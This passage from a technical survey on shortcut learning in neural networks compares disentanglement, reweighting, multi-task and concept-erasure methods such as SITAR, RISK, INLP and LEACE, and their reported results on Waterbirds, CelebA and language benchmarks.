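| Conditional independence | 9% | 9% | 19% | 25% | 15.5% |

Conditional independence cut the error on non-smiling men from 49% to 25%, but full independence did almost as well on this group, at 26%. The methods differ mainly in the common groups, because full independence mostly moved errors there from the rare groups and left the average error unchanged. This is what one would expect if a block has to give up information about its own attribute. An inverted test set would hide these added errors because it contains few images from the common groups. Conditional independence didn't solve the problem completely, since non-smiling men still had almost three times the error rate of smiling men.

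The method requires someone to label the attributes and know in advance which correlation is unwanted. The attributes must also be discrete, because the shuffle needs groups of images with exactly the same value. Some labels can be missing, since an image can take part in the shuffle for one attribute without a label for the other. With many labels missing on CelebA, the method still did better than the alternatives when the correlation changed. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of attributes and values. The proof that conditional independence gives the right solution covers only the linear case.

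### Correlated factors without labels

Much of the earlier work on disentanglement used no labels. It relied on variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers, called latents, and then reconstruct the image from them. Training encourages the latents to be independent, in the hope that each will represent one factor of the image, such as an object's size.

*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) shows that learning disentangled representations with independent latents goes wrong when the factors are correlated. The paper's example is foot length and body height. If one latent represented each factor, a model with independent latents would generate tiny feet as often for tall people as for short people, although the training data contain hardly any tall people with tiny feet. It would therefore fit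 the data worse than a model that mixes the two factors. Proposition 1 shows that, under some smoothness conditions, a model with independent latents can match the distribution of correlated data only if its latents are entangled.

A study of 4,260 models measured how much correlation between factors matters in practice. When an object's size was strongly correlated with the viewing angle in a dataset of simple three-dimensional scenes, the models typically used one latent for size and angle changing together and another for deviations from that pattern. A score for how hard the two factors are to separate rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.38 with the strongest correlation. The effect was much smaller on two other datasets, where the score rose from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20.

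A little supervision removed much of the entanglement. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled images to fit a linear regression from the two entangled latents to the true factors, then replaced the latents with the regression's predictions. This lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in only one factor worked better and often separated the factors perfectly, even though the pairs followed the same correlation as the rest of the data.

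### Weaker conditions than independence

Conditional independence needs labels. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, proposed a condition that doesn't. The *support* of a distribution is the set of values that can occur, and it is *factorised* if every value of one latent can occur with every value of the other:

S(z₁, z₂) = S(z₁) × S(z₂)

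Some combinations, such as cows on sand, may be much rarer than others, but they still exist. Independent latents always have a factorised support, but a factorised support doesn't rule out correlation. Wang and Jordan had reached the same condition in 2021 by a causal argument.

To turn this into a penalty, one takes every combination of a z₁ value and a z₂ value found in the batch, including combinations from different images, and measures the distance to the nearest real pair. The penalty is the largest of these distances:

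max over i, j of [ min over k of ‖ (z₁ⁱ, z₂ʲ) − (z₁ᵏ, z₂ᵏ) ‖ ]

The penalty is 0 if all four corners of the square of bird types and backgrounds contain an image, however unequal the numbers. If the batch has images in only the two matching corners, the penalty is 2, the length of the square's side. Batch size therefore matters. With 95% of birds on the matching background, only about half of batches of 50 images would contain both kinds of mismatch, so the penalty would often be positive even for a perfect representation.

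Roth and colleagues added this penalty to a standard variational autoencoder and scored, out of 100, how well each latent encoded only one factor. On the three-dimensional scenes, the penalty raised the median score from 70.7 to 91.2 when no factors were correlated, and from 37.1 to 47.9 when three pairs were. Even with the penalty, the model trained on correlated factors scored well below the unpenalized model trained without correlations.

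*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) drops the distributional condition. It trains a model so that mixing the latents of different images still gives a valid image, which doesn't penalise correlation between the latents. With the correlations that Roth's team used on the same scenes, a similar score fell only from 0.84 to about 0.80. The comparison is loose because each figure is an average of just three training runs and the models differ from the earlier ones in other ways.

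*CAD-VAE* (2025) instead adds a third block for the information the two attributes share, and minimises the conditional mutual information between the two predictions given that block. This lets the other two blocks be independent without losing the shared information. But the task prediction uses both the task block and the shared block, so a shortcut stored in the shared block could still influence the answer.

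Conditioning on a label can discard useful information. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, give the example of recognising walking and running from motion sensors. Walking includes slow strolls and brisk walks, and some people do more of one than the other. If the task block has to be independent of the person's identity among all examples of walking, it must lose information about the kind of walk, and that information helps to tell a brisk walk from a run. This is the same problem as in Proposition 3.1, but within a single label value.

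Hu and Chen's method groups the task representations within each label into clusters and conditions on the cluster instead of the label. Errors in the clusters can make the representation worse, which then makes the clusters worse. To counter this, the method also learns information-preserving weights for the shuffled pairs and uses them to decide which clusters to split. Hu and Chen tested it on classifying coloured digits as odd or even, with the training correlations reversed in the test set. It reached 85.2% accuracy, compared with 79.2% for ordinary training, 66.5% for factorised support and 58.5% for conditioning on the label. Without the learned weights and the splits based on them, accuracy was 77.6%.

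The digits were designed to be a hard case, with strong correlations both between the labels and within them. On four sensor datasets with naturally occurring correlations, conditioning on the label did about as well as ordinary training on three and better on the fourth (78.8% versus 72.7%).

### Removing the correlation from the data

All these methods accept the correlation in the data and change what the blocks must satisfy. Rebalancing removes the correlation itself. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, did this by giving each training example the weight

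u(s₁, s₂) = P(s₁) P(s₂) / P(s₁, s₂)

If the two kinds of bird are equally common and 95% of each appear on the matching background, a matching image gets a weight of 0.25/0.475, or about 0.53, and a mismatched one gets 0.25/0.025, or 10. Each of the four combinations of bird and background then has a quarter of the total weight. The weighted labels are independent, so I(s₁; s₂) = 0 and the premise of Proposition 3.1 no longer holds. A network can then have two independent blocks, each with full information about its own attribute.

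Makar and colleagues also proved that the best possible predictor on the reweighted data uses only the core features, assuming that the label and the shortcut don't cause each other and that the core features can be fully recovered from the image. An independence penalty therefore no longer moves the model away from the best predictor. Their penalty was the maximum mean discrepancy between the representations of images with one shortcut value and those with the other. They showed that using the same penalty without the weights gives a biased model.

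The weights alone would be enough with unlimited data, but with limited data they make training noisy because a few images count heavily. At weights of 0.53 and 10, a thousand images give roughly as much statistical precision as 190 equally weighted ones. The penalty helps by ruling out many models that use the shortcut.

The weights also work only if every combination of label and shortcut occurs in the training data. If no waterbird appears on land, there are no such examples to give more weight to. Requiring conditional independence fails in the same situation, because all the waterbirds have the same background and a leak of "water or land" into z₁ can't be distinguished from information about the bird.

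Balancing the labels may not be enough, even when every combination of label and shortcut occurs. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, confirmed that balancing works on digits with a single artificial shortcut, then changed the setup to make it fail. In one version, a second shortcut was correlated with the label. Balancing for the first shortcut did not remove the second correlation, and accuracy was 56% on the worst group, compared with 65% overall.

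In another version, the colour of a patch of noise depended on both the label and the shortcut attribute. The patch had one colour if both were 0 and another colour otherwise. Balancing made the label and the shortcut independent, but the first colour still meant that the label was 0, and the second still made a label of 1 twice as likely as 0. When the colour no longer depended on the label, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%. For this case, Schrouff and colleagues recommend a penalty that makes the prediction independent of the shortcut within each label value, which is again a form of conditional independence.

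## How can the shortcut be separated when nobody has labelled it?

Most of the methods described so far need shortcut labels for at least part of the training data. Nobody can label a shortcut they haven't noticed, so other methods try to do without these labels. But Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can reliably separate the factors behind a set of images without labels or further assumptions.

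Normal distributions show why. Suppose two independent numbers generate each photograph: z₁ sets how much the bird looks like a waterbird, and z₂ sets how much water is in the background. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2  u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

These new numbers also have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent too. A second generator could take u₁ and u₂, rotate them back and draw the picture. It would produce the same distribution of photographs, but changing either u₁ or u₂ would change both the bird and the background. A method that receives only the photographs can't distinguish the two generators. If it recovers z₁ and z₂, it has separated the first generator's factors but mixed the second's.

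Locatello and colleagues' theorem covers any two or more independent factors that have a probability density. For such factors z, infinitely many one-to-one transformations f leave the distribution unchanged while making every component of f(z) depend on every component of z:

∂fᵢ(z)/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere

This holds even for uniform distributions, although a simple rotation would change them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that more data doesn't help, because the two generators produce the same distribution of images.

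Real images have structure that a method might exploit, so the theorem doesn't rule out success in practice. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the training settings affected the separation more than the choice of method did, and they found no way to pick out the well-separated models without labels.

In shortcut learning, unlike in this setting, the images have task labels. But the core feature and the shortcut feature both predict those labels, so the labels alone aren't enough to tell the two features apart. Without shortcut labels, separating them requires some other source of information.

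### Networks learn the shortcut first

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, assumed that a shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature. They trained two encoders side by side. One produces a vector z_b, meant for the shortcut, and the other produces z_i, meant for the core feature. Each encoder has its own classifier, C_b or C_i. Both classifiers receive the combined vector z = [z_i; z_b], but the loss of each updates only its own encoder. The training loss is

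L_dis = W · CE(C_i(z), y) + λ · GCE(C_b(z), y)

CE is cross-entropy. GCE, or generalised cross-entropy, is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the right answer and q is a constant between 0 and 1. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q, so examples the classifier already gets right have more influence, which amplifies whatever C_b learned first.

The weight W measures how difficult an example is for C_b relative to C_i:

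W = CE(C_b(z), y) / [CE(C_i(z), y) + CE(C_b(z), y)]

Suppose C_i gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on two photographs of waterbirds. If C_b gives the right answer 0.99 for the bird on water and 0.1 for the bird on land, the weights are 0.02 and 0.82, so the bird on land counts about 40 times as much in training the core encoder.

Giving extra weight to examples that contradict the shortcut can't make up for having too few different ones. Lee and colleagues showed this by separately varying the number of different images that contradicted the shortcut and the share of each training batch that these images made up. They used digits whose colour usually matched the label, and small photographs whose type of distortion usually did. In the test sets, neither colour nor distortion was correlated with the label.

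| Contradicting images available, as share of dataset | Share of each batch | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 83.8% | 47.0% |
| 5% | 1% | 78.0% | 36.7% |
| 1% | 50% | 67.2% | 33.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 49.9% | 24.0% |

Training on five times as many different images helped more than showing the same few images 50 times as often. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the network memorising exceptions when it sees only a handful, instead of learning the core feature from them.

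Their remedy is to make new exceptions out of ordinary images. They shuffle the z_b vectors within a batch, so that z_swap = [z_i; z̃_b] combines the core vector of one image with the shortcut vector of another. This adds the loss

L_swap = W · CE(C_i(z_swap), y) + λ′ · GCE(C_b(z_swap), ỹ)

where ỹ is the label of the image that supplied z̃_b. A waterbird on water can lend its core vector to a combination with a land background, so the artificial exceptions are as varied as the ordinary images. Swapping starts only after some training, because vectors that still mix the two features would act like mislabelled examples.

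Lee and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier methods on both kinds of image and on face photographs. The task for the faces was to judge age, and most of the women were young and most of the men old. Only 0.5% of the face images used for training contradicted this shortcut.

The method relies on difficulty as a sign that an image contradicts the shortcut. A mislabelled image is difficult for both classifiers, so it gets a weight of around 0.5, far more than the typical waterbird on water in the example above. The assumption about learning order can also fail. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that models sometimes favour a spurious feature that is no easier to learn than the relevant one.

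### Shortcuts are redundant or easy to compress

In language tasks, a common shortcut is word overlap. A model that has to decide whether one sentence follows from another can often get the answer right by checking whether they share most of their words. Wu and Gui (2022), in *Less is Better*, treated such shortcuts as redundant information and tried to remove them by compressing BERT's representation. Their method, RISK, passes the representation z through an autoencoder and predicts the label from the compressed version. Training combines the prediction loss, a loss for reconstructing z, and a projection loss:

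L_proj = λ Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − AᵀA zᵢ‖ + λ ‖AAᵀ − I‖²

The matrix A reduces each vector zᵢ to d numbers, and AᵀA zᵢ is the vector rebuilt from those numbers. The second term keeps the d directions at right angles to each other and of length one. Principal component analysis, the standard way to find a low-dimensional subspace, minimises squared distances. RISK uses unsquared distances, which give outliers less influence.

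Wu and Gui argue that all examples share the core features but some lack the shortcut features, so the best shared subspace should leave the shortcut out. But if most examples contain the shortcut, the examples without it are the outliers. In the square of bird types and backgrounds, with 95% of images at the two matching corners, the best single line is the diagonal through those corners. The average distance to it is 0.05 × √2, or 0.07, compared with 1 for the axis that represents the bird. The diagonal mixes bird and background, so waterbirds on land and landbirds on water fall at the same point on it.

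RISK nevertheless improved accuracy on test sets designed to defeat known shortcuts, and the projection loss contributed most of the gain.

| Task | Test set | Ordinary BERT | RISK | RISK without projection loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | HANS | 61.2% | 71.3% | 64.6% |
| Does the evidence support a claim? | FEVER-Symmetric | 55.1% | 63.9% | 57.7% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | PAWS | 36.1% | 56.5% | 42.1% |

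On data like the training data, RISK's accuracy was within a point of ordinary BERT's or higher, but on PAWS it was only slightly better than chance. The best settings also differed between tasks, and Wu and Gui identified them by accuracy on these same test sets. If the reported models used those settings, some of the missing information about the shortcut came from the test sets. The results support compression as a remedy more strongly than they support Wu and Gui's explanation of why it works.

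Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) observed that networks tend to encode shortcuts with very little information. Their method, *Chroma-VAE*, therefore discards a small subspace and keeps the rest, whereas RISK keeps only a small subspace. They trained a variational autoencoder together with a classifier that could use only a small block of the latents. This classifier needs a compact feature that predicts the label, so training should put the shortcut in that block. A second classifier then learns the task from the remaining latents.

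Chroma-VAE's remaining latents may still contain the shortcut. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) found in *Shortcut Invariance* that the method worked with a nearest-neighbour classifier but lost most of its robustness with logistic regression or a small neural network. They concluded that it had shrunk the shortcut in these latents without removing it. If the background coordinate in the square shrinks from ±1 to ±0.01, it hardly affects the distances between images that a nearest-neighbour classifier uses. But a linear classifier can multiply the coordinate by 300 and recover the faulty score from the first section, horizontal + 3 × vertical.

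Chroma-VAE could also discard the wrong feature. If the data contain no shortcut, or if the core feature is more compact than the shortcut, the small block will probably contain the core feature.

### The shortcut correlates most strongly with the label

Pal and colleagues proposed a different method, SITAR, that keeps all the latents and makes the classifier less sensitive to some of them. They assumed that shortcut latents correlate more strongly with the label than core latents do. For each latent j, they compute

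vⱼ = |corr(μⱼ, y)|

where μⱼ is the encoder's average value for that latent. During training they add noise in proportion to this correlation:

z̄ = z + α (v ⊙ e)

Here e contains independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, and α sets the overall amount of noise. The classifier f has to predict the label from the noisy latents and give similar outputs with and without the noise:

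L = L_VAE + CE(f(z̄), y) + λ ‖f(z) − f(z̄)‖²

The last term penalises sensitivity to the shortcut. For a classifier with a single linear output, f(z) = Σ wⱼzⱼ, the noise changes the output by α Σ wⱼvⱼeⱼ. The noise terms are independent, so the average squared change is

α² Σ vⱼ² wⱼ²

This penalizes the squared weights, most heavily for the latents that correlate most with the label. At the same weight, a latent with a correlation of 0.8 gets 2.56 times the penalty of one with a correlation of 0.5.

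Pal and colleagues derived a similar result for nonlinear classifiers by expanding the loss to second order in the noise, an approximation that requires small α. The squared slope of the classifier's outputs along latent j replaces the squared weight, and the prediction loss gains a term for how sharply the outputs curve. The matrix of slopes is called the Jacobian, so the method is a targeted form of Jacobian regularisation.

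The main ablations, with α up to 1 or more, used coloured digits, and the task was to distinguish 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the label for 90% of the training digits and 10% of those in an inverted test set. SITAR reached 71.5% on the inverted test set, compared with 27.3% for ordinary training. Adding equal noise to every latent didn't help. SITAR also failed when the autoencoder did too little to make its latents independent, because colour was then spread over many of them. SITAR therefore depends on the kind of disentanglement that Locatello and colleagues proved nobody can guarantee.

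These digits also have the required correlation gap by design. Pal and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels at random, so the digit's shape agreed with the label 75% of the time. With two equally common labels, a feature that agrees with the label with probability p has a correlation of 2p − 1 with it. The correlation is therefore 0.8 for colour and 0.5 for shape.

In Waterbirds, by contrast, the kind of bird is more strongly correlated with the label than the background is. The kind of bird defines the label, so its correlation is 1, while the group sizes in the training set give a correlation of 0.87 for the background. If a single latent encoded the kind of bird, SITAR would add more noise to that latent than to the background. The method can work only if the bird's appearance is spread over several latents, each weakly correlated with the label, and the background is concentrated in fewer.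 In practice, SITAR relies on the shortcut being simpler than the core feature, much as Chroma-VAE does.

Noise can also fall on useful features when there is no shortcut. When colours were unrelated to the labels, SITAR was 68.8% accurate on ordinary digits, compared with 74.4% for ordinary training.

SITAR performed best when applied to the representation of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. On the usual version of Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training and 86.7% for Just Train Twice, which retrains a network with extra weight on the images that an ordinary network got wrong. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, SITAR and Just Train Twice both reached 81.1%, compared with 47.2% for ordinary training. Pal and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers. They chose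 the final models by worst-group accuracy on validation images, so the full procedure needed shortcut labels for those images, though not for the training images.

### Several tasks can supply the missing information

A second task can break the symmetry between the original and rotated axes. Suppose one task depends only on the bird, z₁, and another only on the background, z₂. Each task then needs one coordinate on the original axes, but both after the 45-degree rotation. The rotation turns a weight vector of (1, 0) into one with two entries of size 0.71, so the sum of the absolute weights rises from 1 to 1.41. A penalty on this sum therefore favours the original axes.

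Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning*, used this idea to learn a representation from many classification tasks. All tasks share one encoder, and each has its own linear classifier with the penalty

α · (mean absolute weight) + β · H(φ̃)

The first term encourages each task to use few features. In the second term, φ̃ₘ is feature m's share of the total weight across tasks, and H is the entropy of these shares, −Σ φ̃ₘ log φ̃ₘ. The entropy is low when the tasks reuse the same few features, so minimizing it discourages the encoder from making several copies of one factor. At each step, Fumero and colleagues fit the classifiers on one set of examples, then update the encoder to improve the classifiers' predictions on another.

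Fumero and colleagues proved that, with enough tasks, each factor can be identified up to a transformation of that factor alone. They assumed that the factors are independent, that the images determine them through a smooth function, and that the tasks' sets of factors overlap in ways that single out each factor. They expect real data to violate these assumptions, and their proof does not show that any particular training method will find the factors.

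The method did well on artificial images with known factors. In one test, 18 tasks each depended on two of three factors, and factors irrelevant to a task could still correlate with its label. The researchers scored how well each coordinate matched a single factor, and the score out of 100 was 27.8 without the penalties, 71.9 with the first one and 98.8 with both. If β was too large, the features collapsed into a few clusters and the separation failed.

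On Waterbirds, the method raised accuracy for landbirds on water, the worst group, from 52.1% to 73.0%, and for waterbirds on land from 68.5% to 85.0%. It is unclear how much of this improvement the theory explains, because Waterbirds has only two classes, so tasks drawn from its labels would all depend on the same distinction.

A shortcut shared by all the tasks is harder to separate, because the entropy penalty encourages the encoder to keep any feature that is useful for many tasks. *CORE-MTL* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this situation. Its networks perform several tasks on the same photograph, such as labelling every pixel as road, building or sky and estimating its distance. The representation has a semantic part, which all the task predictions use, and a residual part, meant for colour, texture and lighting.

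Knowledge of how shape, colour and lighting produce an image can substitute for part of the missing label. A decoder reconstructs each photograph from surface shape, which it must derive from the semantic part, and from colour and lighting, which it must derive from the residual part. Training also swaps residual parts between photographs, generates new pictures from the combinations, and requires correct task predictions on them. A penalty discourages linear correlation between the two parts.

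Wu and colleagues' theory assumes that the semantic and residual factors are independent, which causes problems when task and shortcut are correlated. The penalty may not have helped when conditions changed. When the model was trained on images from a computer game and tested on real streets, the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes (from 0 to 1), was 0.580 without the penalty and 0.573 at the weight used in the main experiment. Swapping looked more useful, since the score rose from 0.530 without it to 0.566 with a moderate weight.

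These differences may be noise. The method scored 0.573 and 0.566 in the two ablations but 0.544 in the main experiment, apparently with the same settings. The best competing method in the main experiment scored 0.543.

### When no training example contradicts the shortcut

If every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land, the labels "waterbird" and "water background" are identical. Nothing in the training data then distinguishes the core feature from the shortcut, so the method must rely entirely on its underlying assumption to separate them.

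Lee and colleagues' method has nothing to emphasise in this situation, because the shortcut classifier can get every training image right. Swapping doesn't help either, because the core vector of a waterbird can still contain information about water, and a classifier that uses that information will get every swapped example right. RISK's argument also fails, since it relies on examples without the shortcut to show that the shortcut isn't a shared feature.

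Pal and colleagues tested several methods under these conditions, training on small images without a pretrained network. Learning from Failure, the method from which Lee and colleagues took the weight W, did no better than ordinary training. The table gives worst-group accuracy. In the "attractive" task, the shortcut was whether the person was smiling.

| Method | CelebA, blond hair | CelebA, attractive | Waterbirds |
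|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.5% | 15.3% | 23.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 26.3% | 20.9% | 18.8% |
| Learning from Failure | 25.3% | 15.5% | 22.2% |
| Chroma-VAE | 54.4% | 53.1% | 11.2% |
| SITAR | 58.9% | 61.0% | 31.0% |

Chroma-VAE and SITAR can work even when no training example breaks the shortcut, because they assume something about the shortcut's form. Both helped considerably on the faces, but random guessing would score about 50% in every group. Compared with guessing, SITAR's gains on the faces are modest and its 31.0% on Waterbirds is a failure. Pal and colleagues attribute the Waterbirds result to the background, which covers much of the picture and is hard to confine to a few latents. SITAR did much better on the coloured digits. When every training colour matched its label, it scored 70.3% on the inverted test set, while ordinary training, Just Train Twice and Learning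 from Failure all scored 0%.

Having several tasks doesn't automatically resolve the ambiguity. Fumero and colleagues' proof no longer applies when a core feature and a shortcut always match, because the two aren't independent. An additional task could help if it came with images in which they differ, but those images would be the exceptions missing from the original data.

CORE-MTL tries to create the exceptions by swapping residual parts, which works only to the extent that the shortcut is already in the residual part. Wu and colleagues tested this on street photographs by giving each class of object a fixed artificial colour, then exchanging the colours between classes at test time. The overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 0.830 to 0.374. The five comparison methods scored between 0.336 and 0.360 after the exchange, so CORE-MTL reduced reliance on colour only slightly.

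## Can a shortcut be removed from a network that is already trained?

Most of the methods so far change how a network learns its representation. Concept erasure instead edits the representations of an already trained network, which takes much less compute than retraining. The simplest version trains a linear probe to predict the shortcut, projects the probe's direction out of every representation, and trains a new final layer on the edited representations.

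If the shortcut spans several directions, the hard part is finding a matrix V whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions. The projection then replaces each representation h with (I − VVᵀ)h.

*Iterative null-space projection* (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, finds the directions one after another. Each round trains a probe and then projects the representations onto the probe's null space, the set of directions that have no effect on its output. *Amnesic Probing* applied this method to BERT.

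### Erasure with a guarantee against linear classifiers

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) showed in *LEACE* that erasure needs far fewer directions than INLP removes. Their aim was *linear guardedness*, which means that no linear predictor of the concept can use the representation to reach a lower loss than a predictor that always gives the same output. This must hold for every convex loss, including cross-entropy.

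"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" proves that a representation is linearly guarded, meaning no linear predictor of the concept beats a constant, exactly when its average is the same for every value of the concept. One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that a linear predictor's loss is at least as large as it would be if every image's representation were replaced by its class average. If those averages are equal, the predictor can't tell the classes apart, so a constant does just as well.

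Equal averages are the same thing as zero covariance between the representation x and the concept label z. Let Σ_xz be the matrix of covariances between each coordinate of x and each entry of z. A linear edit x → Px + b turns it into PΣ_xz, so the edit guards the concept if and only if

PΣ_xz = 0

For a concept with two values, Σ_xz gives a single direction, the line between the two class averages. For a concept with k values, k − 1 directions are enough. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment with 18 tags, LEACE removed 17 directions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common tag. Erasure harmed BERT's word predictions most at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, so some of the harm from INLP probably had little to do with parts of speech.

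Many matrices P satisfy the condition. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that moves the representations least, measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺ Π W (x − E[x])

W is the whitening matrix, which rescales the data to have equal variance in all directions, and W⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which undoes the rescaling. Π is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_xz. The formula whitens the data, picks out the part that correlates with the concept, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it from the original data. The result is usually an *oblique projection*, which moves points at a slant rather than perpendicularly. The condition determines which directions must be removed but not where the points end up, so LEACE chooses where to move them to keep the change to the data small.

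### What LEACE does to correlated data

The square of bird types and backgrounds illustrates both what the guarantee covers and its drawback. The bird coordinate b and the background coordinate s are each ±1. If the two kinds of bird are equally common and 95% of each appear on the matching background, b and s have a correlation of 0.9. The covariances with the background are then 0.9 for b and 1 for s, and LEACE maps (b, s) to (b − 0.9s, 0).

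| Group | Share of images | Position before | Horizontal position after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 47.5% | (1, 1) | 0.1 |
| Landbird on land | 47.5% | (−1, −1) | −0.1 |
| Waterbird on land | 2.5% | (1, −1) | 1.9 |
| Landbird on water | 2.5% | (−1, 1) | −1.9 |

The average position is now 0 for both backgrounds, as the guarantee requires. A logistic regression trained to predict the background would learn a weight of zero, because large errors on the rare images cancel the small gains on the common ones.

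Some classifiers can still detect the background. Water backgrounds have values of 0.1 and −1.9 and land backgrounds have values of −0.1 and 1.9, so a nonlinear classifier can identify all of them. Even a linear rule that predicts "water" for every positive value is right on 95% of images. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to convex losses, not to accuracy.

The goal itself also has a problem. A representation that contained only the bird would still predict the background with 95% accuracy, so it would fail the condition for linear guardedness. LEACE therefore has to subtract some background from the bird coordinate to make the averages match. This leaves the common groups only 0.1 from the decision boundary and the rare groups 1.9 away. With any noise, most errors would fall on images from the common groups.

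Holstege, Wouters and colleagues found this pattern on Waterbirds in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2024). They trained networks on a version where bird and background matched in 90% of images, then erased the background from the networks' representations and fitted a new final layer. The table gives accuracy on the test images.

| Group | Ordinary training | INLP | LEACE |
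|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land (common) | 98.4% | 71.8% | 61.1% |
| Waterbird on water (common) | 92.0% | 79.7% | 78.6% |
| Landbird on water (rare) | 77.5% | 89.8% | 91.1% |
| Waterbird on land (rare) | 72.9% | 92.7% | 95.4% |

Erasure reversed the shortcut, so the classifiers did worst on birds that matched their backgrounds. Both methods would have looked successful on an inverted test set.

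Fitting the eraser on rebalanced data would avoid this. In the square, the covariances with the background would become 0 and 1, and LEACE would remove the vertical axis exactly. But rebalancing requires examples of every combination of bird and background, and anyone who has them can also retrain the final layer on them without erasing anything.

Groups with equal average representations over a whole dataset can also still differ within a single task label. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, which were used to predict each person's profession. They measured bias by how much the rate of correct predictions for each profession differed between women and men. This gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the profession classifier on the edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1% and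 the gap to 0.158.

Extending the guarantee to nonlinear classifiers looks hard. Belrose and colleagues note that erasers built for one kind of nonlinear classifier, defined by a kernel, don't work well against another. They conjecture that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering a concept without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. Even if a classifier is linear, a second classifier can recover some of an erased concept from the first one's output probabilities.

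### A probe for the shortcut also uses the core feature

INLP depends on its probes picking out only the shortcut. Belinkov and others had already pointed out that a probe will use any correlated feature that raises its accuracy. In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed that a probe can use the core feature even when that feature can't raise the probe's accuracy at all.

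Their Lemma 3.1 assumes a frozen, disentangled representation [z_m, z_p], with task features in z_m and shortcut features in z_p. The shortcut features alone can classify the shortcut perfectly. The probe maximises its margin, meaning the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training examples. Logistic regression on separable data also ends up at this solution if it trains for long enough. Now take the best probe that uses only z_p, and look at the examples nearest its boundary. The lemma states that if z_m also separates the shortcut labels of those few examples, then the probe that training actually finds is

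c(z) = w_p·z_p + w_m·z_m, with w_m ≠ 0

Tilting the probe slightly towards the task features increases the margin because it moves the nearest examples further from the boundary. Other examples may move closer, but they start far enough away that they don't limit the margin.

In a variation on the square, the vertical coordinate also expresses how strongly the background shows. Birds on matching backgrounds are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the background is faint, and birds on the wrong background are at (1, −3) and (−1, 3), where it is strong. The vertical coordinate classifies every background correctly with a margin of 1, but the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 does so with a margin of 1.41. Training therefore favors the diagonal, although half of its squared length lies along the bird axis.

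Projecting out that diagonal sends both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (0, 0), so no later layer can separate waterbirds on water from landbirds on land. The mismatched birds move to (2, −2) and (−2, 2).

More rounds of INLP don't repair the damage. Kumar and colleagues proved that the first projection irreversibly mixes the task features with the shortcut features or deletes part of the task features. Each later projection shortens the vectors further if they still have some length along the new probe's direction, so enough rounds may reduce them to zero.

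To test this on real networks, Kumar and colleagues trained each classifier only on examples with a single value of the shortcut, so that the shortcut could not help. Erasing the shortcut from such a "clean" classifier should change nothing. They then kept the task classifier fixed and fitted INLP on data in which task and shortcut were correlated to different degrees.

In one artificial dataset, the task was to detect number words in a sentence, and the shortcut was the sentence's length. INLP eventually reduced the task classifier to 50% accuracy, the level of guessing, and did so faster when the task and the shortcut were more strongly correlated. In MultiNLI, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the shortcut was the presence of negation words such as "never". The classifier again ended at the level of guessing for every correlation above zero. On two collections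 of tweets, where INLP was used to erase the author's gender or race, accuracy ended below 60%.

Stopping early is the usual precaution, but it can leave the classifier worse than before the erasure. On the artificial sentences, when task and shortcut labels agreed 80% of the time, task accuracy began to drop after about seven projections. By then, the projections had made a classifier that originally ignored sentence length depend on it, so that changing the length shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

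This result also weakens the argument in *Amnesic Probing*, which took a drop in performance after a concept was erased as evidence that the model used that concept. Kumar and colleagues produced such drops in classifiers that did not use the concept.

Adversarial removal fared little better in their tests. It reduced reliance on negation in MultiNLI without eliminating it, and it made a classifier that had not used the shortcut start to rely on it. The adversary's accuracy was also a poor measure of success. When the shortcut and task labels are correlated, an adversary can predict the shortcut from the task features alone, so its accuracy should stay above chance even after perfect removal. Accuracy at the level expected after perfect removal still doesn't prove that the shortcut is gone.

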